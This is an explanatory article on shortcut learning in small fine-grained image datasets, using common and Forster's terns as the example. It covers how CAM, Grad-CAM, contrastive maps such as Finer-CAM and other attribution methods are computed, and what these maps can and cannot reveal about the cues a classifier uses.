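# Using localisation maps to check what a fine-tuned image classifier has learned

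## What is being checked, and why small sets of similar classes make it hard

A localisation map is a heatmap over an image that marks the regions credited with raising an image classifier's score for a class. When a classifier trained on a small collection of photographs sorts its test photographs correctly, the people who trained it often use these maps to check whether it relies on the object or on something else that happened to accompany the label.

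The common tern and Forster's tern are both pale seabirds with a black cap, and birdwatchers tell them apart by small differences such as the colour of the bill and the shade of the wingtips. Networks confuse them too, and *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses them as an example of an easily confused pair. The warden of a North American wetland might want software that distinguishes them, but have only a few dozen photographs of each. Classes are roughly that size in CUB-200-2011, the standard research collection of bird photographs. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) describes it as 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 41 to 60 of each, and says many of the species differ only in plumage detail or bill shape. About half of the photographs are used for testing, which leaves some thirty per species for training.

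### The classifier and its training

The warden would probably start from a convolutional network. Such a network holds many filters, each a small grid of weights, say five by five. A filter slides across the image, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to those feature maps, and so on, so that early filters respond to edges and blotches of colour and late ones to larger, more complicated patterns. Many networks then average each of the last feature maps into a single number, *a*ₖ. For each class *c* the last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers:

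*z*_c = *b*_c + Σₖ *w*_c,k *a*ₖ

This raw score, *z*_c, is the logit of the class. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. With a logit of 2.0 for common tern and 0.5 for Forster's tern, the probability of common tern is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), about 82%.

Training goes through the labelled photographs many times, adjusting the weights to make the correct labels more probable. It uses only the photographs and their labels, and has no term that refers to bills.

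Sixty photographs are far too few to set millions of weights from a random start, so people begin with a network already trained on a large photo collection such as ImageNet, a step called pretraining. Fine-tuning replaces the last layer with a new one that has an output for each tern, then trains the network further on the tern photographs. This training can change all the weights, or only those in the new layer while the rest stay frozen. Daga and Ramu describe the usual compromise, which is to train the new layer first, then unfreeze the rest and continue in smaller steps. Pretraining can improve accuracy a lot. In *The Utility of Feature Reuse*, Shadman, Murshed and colleagues (2020) had 100 photographs of missile launchers and 130 without one. A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network of modest size, reached 80–87% accuracy on validation images from random weights, 87–89% when they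 trained only the last layer of a pretrained copy, and 98% when they fine-tuned every layer.

Before training, the warden sets aside a random sample of the photographs and after training counts how many of them the classifier labels correctly. This held-out test set is meant to detect a network that has only memorised its training photographs.

### Intended features and shortcuts

The warden wants the classifier to decide by the bill and wingtips. These are the intended features, the properties of the object that the designer wants the classifier to use. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected photographs but not where the classifier will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically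 from it.

Some of these cues carry real information. Forster's terns nest in marshes and common terns more often on sand and gravel, so reeds in the background are evidence of the species. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such links world-induced, and distinguishes them from sampling-induced links, which come from how the images were collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbirds. Whether a world-induced cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (2023) reports that training with varied habitat backgrounds made bird identification more accurate, which is useful in a birding app. But the same cue would give the wrong answer to a warden looking for the occasional Forster's tern on a gravel bank.

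Backgrounds are the cue people worry about most, and pretrained networks get a good deal of information from them even before fine-tuning. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) used an average of 61 photographs of each of 31 jaguars, whose coats differ in the layout of their rosettes. They erased the jaguar from each test photograph, filled the gap with generated scenery, and compared how well networks matched individuals from the scenery alone and from the cut-out animal alone. Three networks did better with the scenery, though they also did rather poorly on whole photographs, so both signals were weak. Even the network that depended least on scenery, which had been pretrained on wildlife, scored about half as well on scenery as on the animal.

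Watermarks and other tags are the clearest examples of shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise particular hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the X-ray. The standard example is a copyright tag on photographs of horses.

Lighting and colour are harder to spot. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, examined 54,305 photographs of single leaves on plain grey or black backgrounds, in 38 classes of crop and disease. He trained a simple classifier on only eight background pixels from each photograph, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. It classified 49.0% of the test photographs correctly, against 2.6% by chance. The same procedure on centred handwritten digits gave 11.7%, against 10% by chance, so the method does not by itself produce high accuracy. Since the plain backgrounds show no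 habitat, the classifier was presumably picking up the lighting and camera settings of each session.

Image quality is a similar cue. Noyan also tested classification using only a measure of each photograph's blur, which gave 11.7% accuracy. Removing the backgrounds lowered this only to 10.0%, because blur affects the leaf as much as the background. Fine-tuned networks show traces of the problem too. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) fine-tuned a network on 15 of these classes, with extra training meant to suppress the background. The network still labelled 23.6% of background-only images correctly, compared with 6.7% expected by chance. Leaf outlines left by imperfect masking may explain part of that.

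The remaining kind is framing, which covers the bird's position, size and orientation in the picture. If one photographer crops tightly and the other does not, and each mostly photographs a different species, the bird's size in the frame predicts the label.

### Why the test score does not expose a shared shortcut

Suppose every Forster's tern in the collection stands among reeds and every common tern on sand. If the photographs are split at random, the test set will have the same pattern. A rule based on the bill and a rule based on the background will then give the same answer on every test photograph, so their scores will be the same. More generally, the accuracies of two rules can differ by no more than the share of test photographs on which the rules disagree. If two photographs in a hundred break the pattern, the accuracies can differ by at most two percentage points.

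Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position or the number of white pixels was each enough to tell the two classes apart. A small network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, which showed that it had learned position.

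The same thing happens with pretrained networks and real images. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) selected breast MRI slices so that, in both the training and the validation data, all slices with a tumour came from scanners of one magnetic field strength and all slices without a tumour came from scanners of another. People cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 99% on the validation slices but 52% on patients chosen without that link. The same network trained on ordinary random samples reached 77–82% on those patients. When the cue was whether the slice was upside down, the figures were 100% and 52%. Ten repetitions with newly drawn patients gave much the same result.

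In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of such a link by giving each ImageNet class its own JPEG compression setting and applying it to a larger or smaller share of that class's images. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images that carried the same link and fell on the original test images. A network that depends on a shortcut can therefore score higher on a test set that shares it. The obvious remedy is a test set from other sites and cameras, but someone with sixty photographs seldom has one.

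### What chance does in a small collection

The link between species and backgrounds such as reeds or sand has a reason, but in a small collection a background trait can also match the labels by chance. Suppose there are five photographs of each species, and each photograph independently has a 50% chance of including a cloud. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes for the ten photographs. In two of them, the trait matches the labels perfectly, with clouds behind all the common terns and none of the Forster's terns, or the reverse. The probability of a perfect match is therefore 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

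But photographs have many traits. With 100 independent traits, the probability that at least one lines up perfectly is 1 − (1 − 2/1024)¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. If one photograph may break the pattern, the probability rises to 22/1024 for a single trait and about 89% for 100 traits. The number 100 is a guess. Real traits tend to occur together (cloud, flat light, grey water), which lowers the effective number, but a network can also detect traits that people have no names for, which raises it.

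With thirty photographs of each species, it is virtually impossible for any trait to match the label perfectly by chance, but weaker matches are still likely. Among 100 traits, the probability that at least one matches the label in 40 or more of the 60 photographs is about three in four. However, the photographs are rarely independent. If the photographs of each species come from five outings, and each outing had one sky and one camera setting, there are only five independent samples per species, and the probability that at least one of 100 traits matches the label perfectly is again 18%.

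An alignment that arose by chance in the training photographs should not hold in new ones, so the test score should drop. With a small collection, this check is unreliable. If there are only four test photographs, a rule no better than a coin toss gets three or more right with probability 5/16. A random split also puts photographs from the same outing in both the training and test sets, so the alignment is present in both. Daga and Ramu found a leak of this kind in a set of retinal scans, where splitting by image meant that about 77% of the test images came from patients who also had an image in the training set. However, splitting by patient instead changed the main scores by less than the variation between training runs.

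Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, make the same point about classifiers that learn a class from a handful of images. If the birds in the training images sit on branches, the classifier may learn to identify birds by the branches and then miss birds on grass.

### Why similar classes make it worse

A network can use the whole bird to tell a tern from a crow, so a cloud in the background adds nothing. The two terns differ only in the bill and wingtips, which cover perhaps a few hundred pixels, while the background fills most of the frame.

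*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes this more precise by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the class. When both colours were correct 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its size increased relative to the square. With the size ratio fixed at four, the network relied too heavily on the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square. So a classifier can rely on an accidental cue because it is large, even if the cue predicts the label no better than the bill does.

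In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that an easier cue can also slow the learning of the true feature. They trained small networks on artificial data with one true feature and one simpler, merely correlated cue. With unlimited data the network eventually learned the true feature, even when the two agreed 99% of the time, but with limited data the delay led to worse performance. The warden has only sixty photographs, so the limited-data result is the relevant one.

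In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) measured background bias directly in bird classifiers. They trained the classifiers on all 200 CUB species, then tested them on Waterbirds, which shows CUB birds pasted onto other scenes. The classifiers included ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

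| Network | Layers trained | Accuracy, ordinary test photographs | Accuracy, birds on new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | last only | 88.0% | 66.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | all | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| ViT-B | last only | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| ViT-B | all | 89.4% | 68.4% |

The four classifiers score within two points of each other on the ordinary test, but their scores spread over more than ten points when the backgrounds are changed. Some of the loss may come from the cutting and pasting, but that would hardly explain why fine-tuning every layer helped one network and hurt the other. Freezing the pretrained layers doesn't prevent a classifier from using the background, because their filters already respond to reeds and sand, and the last layer can put weight on those as easily as on bills.

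### What a heatmap would have to settle

Zhou and colleagues point out that one can test for a suspected shortcut by comparing the predictions for images with and without the cue. This is more direct than using a heatmap, but nobody can list every cue beforehand. So people train the classifier first and then look through heatmaps for anything odd. These heatmaps often come from Grad-CAM, which builds them from a network's late feature maps. The search only works if the heatmaps show the cues that matter.

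Shadman and colleagues drew maps for four test photographs of missile launchers. They saw that after fine-tuning the heat had moved from the surroundings onto the launcher, and took this as support for the classifier. The network scored 96–98% on validation images but 83% on 65 images from other sources, and four maps with heat in the right place do not explain the lower score.

The warden is in the same position. Heat on the tern's head is consistent with a network that relies on the bill, but also with one that relies on the colour cast of a single overcast afternoon, since the cast covers the bird as well as the sky. Heat on the reeds may mean that the score depends on the reeds, or that the map is wrong. What can the warden conclude from a heatmap when there are few photographs and the classes are this similar?

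## How localisation maps are computed and what they leave out

The conclusions the warden can draw from a heatmap depend on how the software computes it. The two best-known methods, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM, both start from the feature maps of a late layer. These maps are small grids, but each cell still corresponds to a place in the photograph, so a method that measures how much each map adds to a logit can also show where in the photograph that contribution comes from.

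### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) as a way of finding objects with a network whose training photographs had only class labels. It needs a network of the kind described earlier, which computes the logits directly from the averages *a*ₖ of its last feature maps. Write *A*ₖ(*i*,*j*) for the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *N* for the number of cells in the grid. Then

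*a*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σ_ij *A*ₖ(*i*,*j*)

Putting this into the formula for the logit and changing the order of the sums gives

*z*_c = *b*_c + (1/*N*) Σ_ij *M*_c(*i*,*j*), where *M*_c(*i*,*j*) = Σₖ *w*_c,k *A*ₖ(*i*,*j*)

The grid *M*_c is the class activation map. The logit is exactly the average of the map's cells plus the constant *b*_c, so for this kind of network the map shows how much each cell contributes to the logit.

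Suppose a network has two feature maps of two by two cells. *A*₁ has a 4 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, and *A*₂ has a 2 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Their averages are 1 and 0.5. If the weights for class *c* are 1.0 and 0.5 and the constant is zero, the logit is 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The map has 1.0 × 4 = 4 in the top left and 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the bottom right, so 80% of the heat is in the top left. The top left also contributes 80% of the logit (1.0 of the 1.25).

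Zhou, Khosla and colleagues tested the method on the CUB birds dataset. They drew a box around the hottest region of each map and compared it with a box that people had drawn around the bird. They counted the boxes as matching if their overlap was at least half of the area they covered together. The boxes matched in 41.0% of the photographs, against 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to the boxes from the maps and classifying them again raised accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. These results show that the maps carry information about where the bird is. Some of the misses may occur because a map correctly marks only a distinctive head, which gives a box too small for the whole bird.

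### Grad-CAM

Some networks, such as the older VGG-16, have several more layers between the last feature maps and the logits, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) solved this by using gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to a cell is the rate at which the logit would change if the cell's value changed slightly. Software can compute it for every cell at once, using the same backward calculation as training.

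The procedure starts by running the photograph through the network and storing the last feature maps. It then computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to each cell and averages the gradients over each feature map. This average is the weight of that feature map:

*α*_c,k = (1/*N*) Σ_ij ∂*z*_c/∂*A*ₖ(*i*,*j*)

Next it adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative values with zero:

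*L*_c(*i*,*j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*_c,k *A*ₖ(*i*,*j*))

Finally, the method enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, usually by interpolating between the cells, and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 before colouring them.

When a network averages its last feature maps and feeds the averages to one linear layer, a cell affects the logit only through its map's average. The gradient is therefore *w*_c,k/*N* in every cell, and its mean is the same. Before negative values are set to zero, the Grad-CAM map is the class activation map (CAM) divided by *N*, and rescaling removes that factor. In the toy case, the weights are 0.25 and 0.125 instead of 1.0 and 0.5, and the map has values of 1 and 0.25 instead of 4 and 1, but 80% of the heat is still in the top left. ResNets have this structure, so if the warden fine-tunes a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM on its last feature maps gives CAM without the negative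 values.

The match depends on using the last feature maps and the logit. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows that starting from the softmax probability instead gives a weighted sum of differences between the class maps, which approaches zero when the network assigns one class a probability close to 1. With an earlier layer, or a network that has more layers after the feature maps, the weights are only local slopes, so the map no longer adds up to the logit and is only an approximation.

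### Other attribution methods

CAM and Grad-CAM are attribution methods, which assign parts of an input a share of the credit for an output. The simplest attribution method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The resulting map has the full resolution of the photograph but is often speckled, because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients over many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added.

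A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be close to zero for an important feature if the score has already levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image, often plain black, and gradually changing it into the photograph. Pixel *i*, with value *x*ᵢ in the photograph and *x*′ᵢ in the baseline, gets credit equal to (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) times the average gradient along the way. As Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy*, these credits add up to the difference between the scores of the photograph and the baseline. But with a black baseline, a black pixel has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, so a tern's black cap stays dark on the map however much the network depends on it.

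Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the logit to the pixels. At each layer, it divides each unit's credit among its inputs, roughly in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total constant. The rules for dividing the credit differ between types of layer, so someone has to work them out for each new architecture.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. It slides a grey square over the photograph and records how far the class score drops at each position. Since this measures real changes in the output, Selvaraju and colleagues used it as a reference for Grad-CAM. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two kinds of map was 0.254. That was higher than for the other methods they compared but still low, since identical rankings would score 1. The result also depends on the size of the square, and they preferred 35 pixels after trying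 widths from 10 to 90.

LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar colour, hides random selections of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible. The model's coefficients are the credits. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the score from adding a region to a random selection of the others. Calculating it exactly would require every possible selection, and even 49 regions have about 563 trillion, so in practice SHAP approximates the value.

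Score-CAM keeps the feature maps of Grad-CAM but replaces the gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask over the photograph, and takes the class score of the masked photograph as that map's weight. This requires a separate run of the network for every feature map. Cai reports that Score-CAM took over 32 hours with a ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes. LayerCAM keeps the gradients but doesn't average them. It multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, ignoring negative gradients, which makes it better suited to earlier layers, where gradients vary from place to place.

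Speed matters little with sixty photographs. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM took about 27 milliseconds per image and occlusion 11 seconds. At that speed, the warden could make occlusion maps of the whole collection in 11 minutes. The quality of the maps is harder to compare. Kanamugire and Djoumessi fine-tuned four pretrained networks to detect malaria in images of blood cells, and found that Grad-CAM and Score-CAM consistently marked the relevant regions, while integrated gradients and SHAP gave less targeted maps. Some of that difference may come from resolution, because a map with a few large blocks looks more focused than one with thousands of scattered pixels, even if both assign credit equally well. When Kanamugire and Djoumessi added noise or blur to the images, the maps from all four methods deteriorated. This happened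 at noise levels that could occur in a clinic, even where the predictions were still accurate.

### Maps for vision transformers

A vision transformer represents an image as a set of tokens, which are lists of numbers, instead of the feature maps described so far. ViT-B/16, a standard model, uses one token for each of the 14 by 14 patches in a 224-pixel image. Its layers update each token through attention, which combines information from all the tokens. The model computes the logits from one additional token, the class token.

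To apply Grad-CAM, programmers drop the class token, arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid, and treat each position in the tokens' lists of numbers as one feature map. They then proceed as before. The patch tokens that leave the last block have no effect on the logits, so their gradients are zero and the map is nearly blank. To avoid this, programmers usually take the tokens as they enter the last block, before its attention step. By then, earlier attention steps have mixed information from all over the image into each token, so a token's position indicates only roughly where its content came from.

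One could also take the tokens from many other places in the network, and weight them in more than one way. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible maps for a single ViT-B/16. They drew these maps for a photograph of a terrier that the network classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Of the 175 papers they reviewed that used Grad-CAM or a related method on transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. A reader of such a paper often can't tell which of the possible maps it shows, and an author can choose the most convincing one, perhaps without noticing.

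Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, a standard one, on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. The table gives some of their Grad-CAM results, showing how often the hottest point fell inside a box around the object and how much of the total heat fell inside the object's exact outline.

| Network | Type | Hottest point in box | Heat inside outline |
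|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 98% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 | attention among all patches | 93% | 56% |
| Swin-B | attention within small windows | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 70% | 39% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 55% | 27% |
| Random map | none | about 60% | 18% |

The figures for the box are less impressive than they look, because the objects are large and mostly central, so a random point lands in the box about 60% of the time. By the stricter measure, Grad-CAM does about as well on ViT-B/16 as on the ResNet, but fails on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. *HiLRP* (2026), which compares 14 methods on 10 architectures, also finds that Grad-CAM fails with linear attention, and that no earlier method is reliable for every family of vision transformer. Small changes to Grad-CAM's formula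 can also matter. Grad-CAM++, a variant with a more complicated weighting, was as stable as Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 slight changes to the image could alter its map drastically.

Heat on the object is still weak evidence that a map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network uses. Nishankar and colleagues tried to test faithfulness separately by altering random sets of pixels and checking whether the score changed more when the map highlighted those pixels more strongly. The average correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 across all methods and networks, which they could not distinguish from noise. There is therefore decent evidence that Grad-CAM locates the object for many transformers, but this test gave no evidence that it locates the cue the network uses.

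Attention rollout is another kind of map, available for transformers but not for convolutional networks. It combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the class token. Its formula doesn't include the class, so it produces the same map of a given photograph for common tern and Forster's tern. The map may show roughly where information came from, but not which species that information favoured.

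### What the finished picture hides

The last feature maps of a ResNet have 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which may be a larger area than a tern's bill and wingtips combined. A map this coarse can't separate the bill from the cap beside it. Interpolation makes this easy to forget because it turns the map's 49 values into smooth contours that seem to follow the shape of the head.

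The value in a cell also depends on parts of the photograph outside the square beneath it. A filter three cells wide in the last layer draws on an area 96 pixels across, and the layers before it widen that area further, so reeds next to a bird can add to the heat shown on the bird.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues obtained finer grids, of 13 or 14 cells a side, by removing the final layers of some networks and retraining them. For GoogLeNet, going from 7 to 14 cells a side reduced the share of ImageNet photographs in which the method failed to locate the object from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the network also classified slightly less accurately. Taking the feature maps from an earlier layer also gives a finer grid, without changing the network. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps became steadily worse at locating the object as they moved to earlier layers, whose filters respond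 to local detail and not to whole parts. Two people who examine the same classifier and photograph can therefore get different maps just by choosing different layers.

The cut at zero removes evidence against the class. Suppose the toy network has another feature map with a 3 in the top right and a weight of −1.0. The logit falls from 1.25 to 0.5, and the top right cell of the map becomes −3. The cut sets that cell to zero, so the heatmap is the same as before. Selvaraju and colleagues used the cut because it improved localisation. Without it, their error on ImageNet, which counts a wrong label or a misplaced box, rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. The cut therefore makes sense for drawing a box around the object, but the negative values may be the most interesting part for someone checking a classifier, and Cai argues that the map before the cut is the real explanation. The negative values are easy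 to recover. Selvaraju and colleagues reversed the sign of the gradients to produce a map of the regions that lower the score. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) proposes a method for transformers that shows both kinds of region. It did somewhat better than three other methods in a test that removed patches in order of importance.

Even with negative values, a map cannot show a cue that works by being absent. For example, a classifier could answer "Forster's tern" when it detects reeds and "common tern" otherwise, using one feature map for reeds and a constant that favours the common tern. For a common tern on sand, that feature map is zero everywhere and the constant is not tied to any position in the grid, so the localisation map for common tern would not show that the decision depended on the absence of reeds.

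Rescaling hides how strong the evidence is. Dividing every value in the toy feature maps by 100 lowers the logit from 1.25 to 0.0125, but rescaling makes the top left cell bright red again. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" was about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, yet the Grad-CAM map for that class still marked the cat neatly. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such manipulation. It also shows that a neat map does not indicate whether the network favours the class. The "tiger cat" logit need not have been small, since softmax compares it with the other logits, but the map shows neither its size nor how it compares.

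A white body and black cap probably raise the logits for both terns, so a Grad-CAM map for common tern may highlight the cap even if it doesn't help the classifier tell the species apart. Grad-CAM can also be applied to the difference between the two logits.

### Where, not what

The most important limit is that the map shows where contributions occur but not which filters produced them. The formula sums over the filter index, *k*, and leaves only the position indices, *i* and *j*. This limit would remain even with a perfect grid and no cut or rescaling.

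Suppose one filter responds to the outline of a wing and another to its shade of grey, and both have the value 4 in the same cell and zero elsewhere. One classifier gives the outline a weight of 1.0 and the shade a weight of 0, and a second classifier reverses these weights. Their maps are identical. If the shade of grey came from an overcast afternoon on which someone photographed most of the Forster's terns, the first classifier uses an intended feature and the second uses a shortcut, but nobody could tell from this map which is which.

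A localisation map may also fail to show that a classifier relies on framing. The network averages each feature map over the whole grid, so a filter that responds to white plumage gives a higher average when the bird fills more of the picture. If the classifier used that average as a shortcut, the heat would still fall on the bird, where the warden hopes to see it.

Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat without making clear why the network calls it a "tiger cat". To add detail, they multiplied the map by a sharper one made from a modified input gradient, and the result showed stripes and pointed ears. But even when stripes are visible, the network may be using their pattern, colour, contrast or some other cue. Randomisation tests have also raised doubts about whether such fine detail depends on what the network has learned.

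Their best-known audit relied on evidence from outside the maps. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search. The maps highlighted faces and hair, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype. Heat on a face would be equally consistent with the network using glasses, make-up or a surgical cap. Gender was the likely explanation because the network misclassified several female doctors and male nurses, and because 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

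Other researchers have tried to identify what the network responds to, which the maps don't show, by testing for concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, for which the user collects example images of a concept, such as stripes. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates these examples from other images, then checks whether a step in that direction raises the logit of a class. It gives no locations, so *Visual-TCAV* (2024) combines it with maps of where the network recognises the concept, and also estimates how much the concept adds to the score. The user still has to think of a concept, such as "overcast light", before testing for it. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) finds the concepts automatically, but somebody then has to recognise what each one stands for, and a few dozen photographs of each tern may not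 be enough to separate grey plumage from grey light.

Some cues have no particular location in the image. The scanner's field strength in the breast MRI experiment and the JPEG setting in the ImageNet experiment affected the whole image. Suppose the original toy network also had a feature map that responds to a colour cast, with a 2 in all four cells and a weight of 1.0. The logit would rise from 1.25 to 3.25, and the cast would account for about 62% of it. The localisation map would have 6 in the top left, 3 in the bottom right and 2 in the other cells. A common way of rescaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, which gives 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, exactly the same as without the cast. Software that only divides by the maximum would leave an even haze, which most people would probably take for noise.

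In a real photograph, the response to a colour cast would rarely be so uniform. White feathers show a tint more clearly than dark water does, so a filter that detects the tint may respond most strongly on the bird. The map would then highlight the wing, as it would if the classifier had learned the wingtip pattern.

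## Maps of the difference between two similar classes

An ordinary localisation map for common tern shows the full contribution of the bird's white body to that class's logit, even if the body raises the logit for Forster's tern almost as much. But the choice between the two species depends only on the difference between their logits, so raising both by the same amount leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

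In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) object to single-class maps because a feature's credit can change in them when the predictions don't. Raising the weight of one feature equally for every class in a linear classifier changes no prediction, but it raises the feature's credit in every class's map. They also show a photograph of a black-footed albatross to which a network assigns a probability of 73% for northern fulmar and 22% for black-footed albatross. The Grad-CAM maps for both species highlight the bird. Blurring the regions that count against the albatross in its own map should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 5%. When they instead blurred regions chosen from a map that contrasts the classes, it rose to 84%.

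Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how much the maps for a network's two most probable classes overlap. They took ImageNet photographs the network had classified correctly, compared the hottest 5% of pixels in the two maps, and checked whether the median overlap was below half. Grad-CAM failed this fairly lenient test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. On DenseNet-201, it passed when they used the last convolutional layer but failed when they used the layer just before the classifier. Some overlap is legitimate, since the evidence for two similar classes can lie in the same place, but a map that hardly changes with the class can't show why the network chose one over the other.

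### Finer-CAM

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, keep the Grad-CAM procedure but apply it to a different quantity. They take the gradient of *z*_c − *γz*_d, where *d* is a class similar to *c* and *γ* (gamma) sets the strength of the comparison. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the channel weights subtract:

*L*_c,d(*i*,*j*) = max(0, Σₖ (*α*_c,k − *γ* *α*_d,k) *A*ₖ(*i*,*j*))

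With *γ* = 0 this is Grad-CAM. The method needs no photograph of the rival class, only its logit.

The toy network had a 4 in the top left of one feature map and a 2 in the bottom right of the other. Class *c* had weights of 1.0 and 0.5, which put 80% of the heat in the top left. If the rival's weights are 0.9 and −0.5, its logit is 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and its ordinary map is also hot in the top left. With *γ* = 1, the channel weights become 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0. The map now has 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 in the top left and 1.0 × 2 = 2 in the bottom right, so 83% of the heat is now in the bottom right.

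The logits, 1.25 and 0.65, differ by 0.6. The first channel contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 of that difference, and the second contributes 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is also 83%.

However, Finer-CAM uses *γ* = 0.6 by default. The toy weights are then 0.46 and 0.8, and the map has 1.84 in the top left and 1.6 in the bottom right, so the hot spot stays where it was. It moves only when *γ* exceeds about 0.65. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.6 after masking the hottest pixels and measuring the effect on the class probabilities, although their main measure peaked at 0.8. A lower value keeps more of the object visible, which may make the picture easier to read, but only *γ* = 1 gives the quantity that decides between two classes.

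The default map also averages the channel weights over comparisons with the three most similar classes, before the cut at zero. This is the same as comparing the target's logit with the mean of the three similar classes' logits. The choice of similar class can change the map a lot. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, a yellow bird, Grad-CAM marked the yellow neck and chest, which the similar species share. Comparing the siskin with each of three similar species in turn moved the heat to the wing, the head and the back. The warden has only two classes, so there is nothing to average.

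Subtracting two finished heatmaps gives a different result, because each has already lost its negative values. In the toy network, the finished maps have 4 and 1 for class *c* and 3.6 and 0 for the rival. Subtracting them gives 0.4 and 1, which misses half the heat in the bottom right, because that half came from the rival's negative weight. If the software has also rescaled each map to a maximum of 1, the subtraction gives 0 and 0.25, and the first channel's contribution disappears. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps of real photographs gave noisy results.

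With exactly two classes, the warden could get the same map by applying Grad-CAM to the softmax probability *p* instead of the logit. The gradient of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of *z*_c − *z*_d, and rescaling the map removes the factor *p*(1 − *p*). For very confident predictions, this factor is close to zero and rounding errors can spoil the map, so it's safer to subtract the logits. With more than two classes, the gradient of *p* gives more weight to the more probable rival classes, as Wang and Wang show.

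### How much the comparison improves the maps

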